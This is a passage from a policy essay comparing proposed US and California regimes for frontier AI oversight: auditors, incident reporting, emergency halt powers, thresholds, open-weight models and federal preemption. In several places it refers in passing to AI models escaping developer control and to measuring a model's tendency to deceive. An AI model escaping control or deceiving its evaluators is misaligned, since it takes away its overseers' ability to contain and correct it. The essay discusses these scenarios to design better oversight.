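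That figure cannot show how much the team contributed, and the FAA itself credits many others. Fatal crashes were also so rare that a few more or fewer would have changed the figure a lot. The programme does show that competitors will pool sensitive safety data for many years if they trust the arrangements, although it did not prevent the Washington collision.

All these programmes measured events that happened often enough to guide them. Hospitals could count infections every month, and airlines could count cockpit warnings. An AI programme would have to count boundary crossings and failed safeguards instead of catastrophes.

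### Who would do what

California has started to set up the checks for such a system through two new laws. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both faster.

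Recommendations from a four-person expert panel, which Newsom released on 18 November, would go much further (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The state would set baseline standards, license auditors and make developers undergo independent testing. It would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company has not reported. Developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut a model down, and officials could order them to do so in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on reporting and shutdown powers.

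*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which incident reports cannot do.

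*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives more detail on how the parts connect. Under its proposal, the regulator periodically updates its minimum standards using outside research, developers' own commitments and the combined findings of its examinations. An incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure can trigger an extra examination. The regulator may change the technical rules but may not lower the margin of safety.

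| Proposal | Sets standards | Checks developers | Receives reports | Investigates incidents | Can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | The state | Licensed auditors, possibly assigned by the state | State agencies | – | State officials, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, within federal requirements for frameworks | Licensed private verifiers | An under secretary of commerce; state attorneys general can opt in | – | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
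| MONITOR Act | – | Private verifiers | – | – | Federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Government evaluators inside companies | – | – | Commerce secretary |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal regulator | Government first, perhaps private verifiers later | Federal government | Government, or verifiers acting for it | Named senior officials, with court review |
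| Ortega | Developers, with changes required by an agency | – | A government agency | The same agency | – |

A dash marks a role that the sponsors' summaries and the accounts above do not assign. The SAFE AI Act does require incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The investigations column is the emptiest. Politicians have given far more attention to the power to stop a model than to finding out why it went wrong, but a regulator needs to investigate failures to improve its standards.

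Good incident reports also make the power to halt more effective. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint, an emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and the court needs substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An agency that had only just learned of an escape would struggle to gather that evidence in three days, but it would already have part of its case if it had received reports of two earlier escapes from the same developer.

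The federal government already intervenes in model releases without much of this structure. According to the blueprint, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) records five senators' objections to opaque standards. A developer cannot learn much from a refusal if the government doesn't tell it which test its model failed.

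The timing of the SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious bill, is a weakness. Hashim and colleagues note that its emergency powers would start almost immediately but that most of its other measures would take 18 months. For a year and a half, the government might therefore be able to halt models but lack the routine testing it needs to decide which ones. Congress could reduce the problem by starting incident reporting early, since developers in California already have to report some incidents and would need little time to prepare.

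### Keeping the checkers independent

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. California's panel suggests that state officials should consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that a developer could not hire a friendlier one.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence for this idea. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed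 several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would be enough. Auditors' work would also be harder to check for AI, because repeating a measurement of a model's tendency to deceive is harder than repeating a measurement of smoke.

The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint includes a similar central fund, compulsory rotation, restrictions on staff moving between examiners and developers, and a cap on the share of income a verifier can earn from one developer. The cap would have to be fairly loose, because a verifier that worked only for five developers, each paying the same, would get 20 percent of its income from each. A 10 percent cap would force it to earn at least half its income elsewhere, perhaps from less demanding work.

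The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. Incident reports would be very useful here because they could reveal a verifier's carelessness long before a catastrophe occurred.

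Others would rather have the government do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests, because the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competition might well produce better tests, but the immature science of testing also makes it harder for a regulator to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

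As a compromise, the blueprint would start with government examiners and let private verifiers take over some of the work only if enough capable ones appear. Even then, the verifiers would check only whether a developer had followed its framework. The government would always judge whether the framework was good enough, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do. Starting with government examiners seems better while there are so few companies to examine, provided that Congress pays for them. Demand for private auditors may grow before any of this happens, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

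### Smaller and open-weight developers

A combined regime could require a small company to spend heavily on lawyers, auditors and monitoring staff. Most of the proposals avoid this by exempting small companies. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework and have their compliance audited every year. Assessments by licensed verifiers would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint sets its thresholds at 10^26 training operations and $100 million in yearly training costs, so it could cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

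These thresholds largely resolve the objection about cost, but they may exclude too many developers as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. If a small company learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the regulator would need new legislation to cover it. The blueprint would instead have the regulator adjust its compute threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

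The loop is harder to apply to developers that publish their models' weights, because it depends on being able to correct a fault. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot repair every copy or obey an order to shut them all down, and may never hear how people misuse them. Ortega leaves open-weight models for later research but suggests that whoever hosts one might report incidents. That would help with large hosting companies, but not with a criminal who runs a copy on private computers.

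A fair rule would require an open-weight developer to shut down only the copies it controls, and to do more testing before publication, when it can still decide not to release the model. Some developers would find this burdensome, and a few models might never be released, but reports made after publication could not make up for missed tests.

### Several authorities, one incident

From January 2027, a developer whose stolen model injured someone might have to notify California, New York and the EU's AI Office by different deadlines, and follow separate rules in Illinois. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require reports to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast. An engineer trying to contain the damage should not have to spend the first two days entering the same facts on several forms.

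This duplication is fairly easy to fix. Authorities could accept a common form and give each event a shared number, which would also stop them from counting the same event four times. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the federal government. SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a designated federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, but no such rule exists yet.

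Technology companies would prefer a single national law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the argument of Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which are unrelated to frontier safety. The argument about small businesses is weak for frontier laws, which cover a handful of very rich companies.

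The case against overriding the states is stronger, because the states have made most of the improvements, including New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audit. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought this clause made it worse than nothing as written. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the federal rules had a gap like California's injury condition, no state could close it during those three years.

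Congress has moved towards this view. Trahan's November revision would turn the FRONTIER Act into a federal floor, leaving stricter state laws in force, and neither the SAFE AI Act nor the MONITOR Act would override them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. It will not always be obvious which law is. Suppose that federal law required a report of any escape within 72 hours, while a state required one within 24 hours but only if somebody was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its law would cover fewer escapes. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the state's version, while one that compared them clause by clause might keep the 24-hour deadline for injuries and apply the federal rule to everything else.
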